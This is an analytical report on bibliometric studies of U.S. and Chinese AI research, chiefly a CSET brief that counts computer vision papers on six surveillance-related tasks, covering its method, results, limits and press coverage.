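Chinese and U.S. researchers both favored work from their own country. Chinese researchers still cited U.S. work almost as often as U.S. researchers did, while U.S. researchers cited Chinese work less than half as often as Chinese researchers did. U.S. researchers also cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, although the sample had about six times as many Chinese papers as European ones.

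The sample has serious weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues discarded 43 percent of the papers because they lacked information about the authors. This information came from a Chinese company, so Chinese papers were probably more likely to remain in the sample. Differences in research interests also explain some of the divide. For example, most citations of Deep Forest, a machine learning method from Nanjing University, came from China.

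As the number of researchers in China grows, Chinese papers can get more citations at home and pass the threshold more easily. But U.S. researchers' tendency to overlook Chinese work lowers Chinese papers' citation counts. Home citations are unlikely to explain all of China's rise, because Acharya and Dunn found that citations from abroad to top Chinese papers had increased steadily too.

### Use of the brief and more recent figures

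Few uses of the brief outside CSET are documented, and none can be confirmed in congressional testimony, Congressional Research Service reports or the work of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Other organizations have used CSET's underlying data more than the brief. Stanford University took the publication totals in the AI Index's *Chapter 1* (2024) from CSET, and Axios reported CSET's finding that China was ahead of the United States as a top producer in more than half of AI's fastest-growing fields.

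More recent counts put China ahead in volume. Its share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 percent to less than 25 percent. The research data company Digital Science found that in 2024 China published as much AI research as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* adds that Chinese work received more than 40 percent of citation attention worldwide. Digital Science evidently defines AI more narrowly than CSET does, since it counted about 60,000 publications in 2024, while CSET counted more than 240,000 for 2022 in the AI Index.

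China's share of the 100 most cited AI papers also rose, from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024, according to *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. The top 100 is far more selective than Acharya and Dunn's top 5 percent, but with so few papers, a handful can change the result.

At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2026, mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the contribution from the 50 leading institutions, and Hong Kong for another 7.7 percent. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities took the top four places. These percentages exclude institutions outside the top 50, so they are not directly comparable with China's 31 percent share in 2019 at the 13 conferences Acharya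 and Dunn studied.

The dispute about quality continues partly because a country can lead in the number of highly cited papers and still average fewer citations per paper. AlShebli and colleagues' totals for 2000 through 2021 work out to about 5.4 citations per U.S. AI paper in its first two years, compared with 2.3 per Chinese paper. In 2024, ITIF still described Chinese AI research as having less impact, with fewer citations and less involvement by private companies. By 2026, ITIF put China ahead in both citations and publications.

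In *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026) studied papers in sciences other than AI that use foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Chinese scientists used these models significantly more than U.S. scientists in 2024, but U.S. papers had more impact, even when the models were of similar size.

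## Who produces research useful for visual surveillance: Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, January 2022

Computer vision is the branch of AI in which software interprets images and video. Earlier counts showed that China published the most papers in the field. Those counts are a poor measure of surveillance research, because computer vision also includes work on subjects such as driverless cars and handwriting. Acharya and colleagues therefore counted only papers on tasks that could help identify or monitor people. They worried that governments might use this research for repression, and gave the example of Xinjiang, where the Chinese government tracks the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, partly through facial recognition.

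### Counting tasks instead of clusters

The other two briefs relied on research clusters, which do not always match a single task. Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021) found this in *Measuring AI Development*, a CSET data brief from the month before. They chose 14 important papers on re-identification (recognizing the same person or object in footage from different cameras) and found 12 of them in one cluster. For image synthesis, the generation of realistic pictures, the most promising cluster lacked five of their 12 chosen papers and contained much unrelated work, so they left image synthesis out of the rest of their publication analysis.

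Acharya and colleagues instead labeled each paper by task, meaning the particular problem it addresses. Papers With Code lists more than a thousand computer vision tasks. To find them in papers, they used SciREX, a language model that Jain, van Zuylen and colleagues (2020), in *SciREX*, developed with 438 annotated machine learning papers. The model does three things that matter for this count:

1. It marks every phrase that names a task, method, dataset or metric.
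2. It judges whether each one is central to the paper's results or only mentioned in passing.
3. It groups phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "HAR" and "human activity recognition."

Acharya and colleagues trained a version on Papers With Code data and ran it on the titles and abstracts of English-language computer vision papers. They found these papers with a CSET classifier trained on arXiv data.

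The second step is the least reliable. Jain and colleagues found that the model depended heavily on how often a paper mentioned something, and an abstract is too short for repetition to help much. Yousuf, Biswas and colleagues tested SciREX on full papers in *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022). SciREX found 85 percent of the tasks that the reference data listed for each paper, but only 17 percent of the tasks it returned were correct by that standard. The 17 percent figure is probably too low, because the reference data come from Papers With Code, which is incomplete and often words a task differently from the paper.

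Acharya and colleagues give no accuracy figures for titles and abstracts. Their model evidently returned too many terms there as well, since it found over a million in 68,400 papers from 2019, or about 15 per paper. Most of these did not affect the results, because only a few dozen terms counted as surveillance. The greater risk is that the model counted papers that mention face recognition only as a possible application. This would inflate the total but would distort comparisons between countries only if researchers in some countries mentioned such applications more often than those in others.

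### The six tasks

Acharya and colleagues reviewed the hundred most common task terms in computer vision papers from 2019. Most were general, such as object detection. Among terms tied to a particular use, surveillance was the most common use. They took four surveillance tasks from this list, then searched for fast-growing terms and added crowd counting and facial spoofing detection.

| Task | What the software does | Possible use in surveillance |
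|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Matches a face in a photo or video to a database | Identifying people in public places |
| Person re-identification | Recognizes the same person at different times and places | Following someone from camera to camera |
| Action recognition | Identifies what a person is doing, such as running | Finding abnormal behavior in a crowd |
| Emotion recognition | Classifies a person's emotion from a photo or video | Screening travelers for supposed threats |
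| Crowd counting | Counts the people in an image | Monitoring protests |
| Facial spoofing detection | Detects attempts to fool a face recognition system | Stopping activists or journalists from hiding their identity |

All six also have harmless uses. Spoofing detection, for example, protects phones and bank accounts that people unlock with their faces. Acharya and colleagues concede that its link to surveillance may be limited.

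They then looked for other names for each task. They considered a term if SciREX had grouped it with a known term in at least 5 percent of the papers where it appeared, and if including it would increase the number of papers on that task by at least 5 percent. They checked the candidates by hand, and after three rounds they found nothing new. The brief's text gives a final count of 39 terms, but its appendix lists 40.

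Some of these terms are broad. "Face detection," which counts as face recognition, means only finding a face in a picture, as a camera does when it focuses. "Person detection" counts as re-identification, but driverless cars also have to detect people.

In other respects the definition is narrow. Acharya and colleagues excluded:

- tasks that concern vehicles or objects, such as vehicle re-identification;
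- general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety," which do not name a research task;
- tasks with many other uses, such as image denoising, which improves wedding photos as well as security footage;
- more basic steps such as face alignment, which face recognition needs but photo filters also use.

A paper on an excluded subject still counted if SciREX also detected one of the six tasks in it, as it did in 26 percent of the papers that contained the general terms. Including all of those papers would have raised surveillance's share of computer vision research to just under 7 percent, so excluding the rest made little difference to the result.

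### Growth and China's share

Researchers published about 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 through 2019. About 14,000 of them, or 5.5 percent, covered at least one of the six tasks, and this share stayed fairly stable. China's share of the surveillance papers rose from 36 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2019, while other regions' shares held steady or fell.

The number of papers on three tasks grew by more than 30 percent a year. Person re-identification papers increased from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, or about 41 percent a year. In 2019 there were also 189 papers on crowd counting and 83 on spoofing detection. Together the three tasks made up less than a quarter of that year's 3,713 surveillance papers.

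China's share of papers over the five years was highest in person re-identification (56 percent), crowd counting (46 percent) and spoofing detection (42 percent), according to figures in a news article on the brief (Weiss, 2022). It was 39 percent in face recognition, 35 percent in action recognition and 32 percent in emotion recognition.

The number of papers is certainly higher today. OODA Loop reports a later CSET finding that computer vision research grew by 121 percent between 2017 and 2022.

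### Why China publishes so much surveillance research

China could publish many surveillance papers because it does a lot of AI research, because its AI researchers favor computer vision, or because its computer vision researchers favor surveillance. The last two can be separated by multiplying computer vision's share of AI papers by surveillance's share of computer vision papers:

China: 0.39 × 0.06 ≈ 2.3 percent of AI papers

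World: 0.30 × 0.055 ≈ 1.7 percent of AI papers

If Chinese computer vision researchers had worked on surveillance at the world average rate, the Chinese figure would still be about 2.1 percent. Roughly 70 percent of the gap therefore comes from China's concentration on computer vision. The exact split is uncertain because the 6 percent is rounded, and because the world figure for surveillance covers five years while the two computer vision shares are for 2019.

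The world average includes China, which publishes more than a third of all computer vision papers. Without China, the surveillance share would be about 5.2 percent. In the United States and the European Union, it was 4 percent in 2019, so Chinese computer vision researchers worked on these tasks about one and a half times as often as American and European ones. In India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, the share was between 7 and 8 percent. China's share was thus not unusual by world standards, but it was higher than in the countries with which American officials are most likely to compare it.

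One sentence in the brief contradicts this finding by attributing China's high output to "a particularly large share" of its computer vision research being about surveillance. On the same page, Acharya and colleagues write that this share was not much higher than the world average, which their data support. The word "not" was probably lost in editing, since in the next sentence they attribute China's output to the size of its AI research and its focus on computer vision.

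### How the counting rule changes the ranking

The brief's main results use fractional counting. An appendix also gives the totals under full counting for the ten countries that published the most from 2015 through 2019. These are the top four:

| Country | Full counting | Fractional counting | Share of papers with foreign coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6,293 | 5,600 | 21% |
| United States | 1,894 | 1,326 | 56% |
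| India | 1,681 | 1,596 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 751 | 483 | 64% |

China leads the United States by 3.3 to 1 under full counting and 4.2 to 1 under fractional counting. The ratio rises because splitting credit for joint papers reduces the U.S. count by 30 percent and China's by only 11 percent. Acharya and colleagues describe the distribution as fairly similar under both rules. That is true of China's lead, but India overtakes the United States for second place under fractional counting.

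According to the appendix, researchers in China and the United States, the two largest research systems, wrote 525 surveillance papers together, or 28 percent of the U.S. total and 8 percent of the Chinese total. Some U.S. analysts worry that research collaborations could contribute to human rights violations in China. Ending collaboration between the two countries would affect a much larger share of the U.S. work than of the Chinese work.

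### Limits of the count

SciREX and the classifier work only on English text, so the brief probably underestimates China's share. Leaving out Chinese-language papers may matter most for research by the police and the military. Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021) found in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* that the overwhelming majority of AI papers by authors affiliated with these forces were in Chinese. But the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police and is the most relevant to domestic surveillance, produced only 470 computer vision papers from 2010 through 2019. Even if all of them were about surveillance, they would add only about 3 percent to the brief's five-year total. Chinese-language papers from universities could change the totals more.

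The count also gives every paper equal weight. Clark and colleagues offer some evidence on influence in re-identification research. Papers with Chinese authors received 60 percent of the citations in their cluster, and China accounted for 58 percent of the country affiliations, so its large share did not come from little-cited papers. U.S. papers were cited more relative to their number, with 13 percent of the affiliations and 24 percent of the citations. China's share of affiliations was also close to the 56 percent that Acharya and colleagues found by counting tasks. That makes it less likely that SciREX's errors produced China's lead, though both analyses draw on the same CSET corpus.

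Clark and colleagues also found that the technology had improved. The best score they recorded on MSMT17, a test that uses footage from 15 cameras, rose from 34 in 2018 to 69.4 by early 2021. They selected five results to show this progress, three by Chinese researchers and two by U.S. researchers.

Much of the progress in surveillance comes from research that the brief does not count. In the most cited re-identification paper of 2019, researchers at several Chinese institutes described a system that tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket. They suggested that better general methods for training neural networks had driven progress more than techniques made for re-identification. A country could therefore contribute a great deal to surveillance technology while publishing few papers on the six tasks.

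### A much higher estimate

Acharya and colleagues suggested that patents could give more direct evidence of interest in using surveillance technology. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues linked more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference to more than 23,000 patents that cited them in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2025. They also read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people.

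The 90 percent and the brief's 5.5 percent measure different things:

| | Acharya and colleagues | Kalluri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | English-language computer vision papers in CSET's corpus, 2015–2019 | Papers from one conference that patents cite, 2010–2020 |
| Method | Software reads titles and abstracts | Researchers read whole documents, including the figures |
| What counts | Any of six tasks | Extracting any kind of data about people |
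| Result | 5.5% | 90% |

Most of the difference comes from the definitions. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. Their category of human data includes images of offices, homes and roads, even if the software only identifies the objects in them. If only data about human bodies and body parts counted, the share would fall to 71 percent of the papers, still far above 5.5 percent. But even that figure would include papers on software that detects pedestrians for driverless cars.

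The sample also favors practical uses because it contains only papers cited in patents. It therefore cannot show what share of all computer vision research extracts data about people.

By reading whole papers, however, Kalluri and colleagues found papers that a search of titles and abstracts would miss because they treat people as one kind of "object." One describes a method for classifying objects and never mentions people in its main text, but small labels in a figure include "person" among the classes. SciREX would probably label such a paper as object classification, and the brief would not count it. The 5.5 percent is best understood as the share of papers that openly address one of six ways to monitor people. The share that could help someone monitor people may be higher.

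The two studies also rank the leading countries differently. Kalluri and colleagues counted papers cited in patents containing surveillance-related words, and found that the United States had more than the next several countries combined, with China second. Their data go back to 1990, when China published much less, and cover a single selective conference. Acharya and Dunn likewise found the United States stronger at leading conferences than in wider counts of papers. The surveillance brief therefore shows that China has a large lead in the volume of recent research, but not that most of the work behind existing products is Chinese.

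Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, instead trace the field's military and surveillance ties through the sponsors of its conferences.

### Press coverage and use in policy

News reports in January 2022 focused on China. iHLS's *China is Global Leader in Major Surveillance Field* is accurate if "leader" means the country with the most papers. Other articles made stronger claims than the data support.

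Weiss wrote that China seemed "far more committed to surveillance infrastructure than the rest of the world." The brief has no data on infrastructure, and it found that Chinese computer vision researchers worked on surveillance only slightly more often than the world average. Weiss also wrote that China's figures exceeded the combined output of the Western world. Acharya and colleagues found this for the three fast-growing tasks, but across all six tasks China published somewhat less than the United States and its allies and partners. The article did mention that surveillance made up less than 10 percent of computer vision research and that the count omitted papers in Chinese.

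The headline of Biometric Update's *China intensifies biometrics, video surveillance research as social credit market builds* fits the growing number of papers. These tasks made up 6 percent of Chinese researchers' computer vision papers in both 2015 and 2019, so the figures don't show a turn toward surveillance, which the headline could also suggest. The article reasoned that China had an advantage in surveillance markets if research levels correlate with product development, as it said they generally do. The brief did not test this, and Acharya and colleagues warn that even perfect publication data could not establish what a country is able to do.

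There is no documented case of a government or legislature relying on the brief. Its one clearly documented use outside the press is a research paper by Yousuf and colleagues, who cite it as an example of finding papers on a specific task. Dunham also co-wrote that paper, and CSET funded the work.
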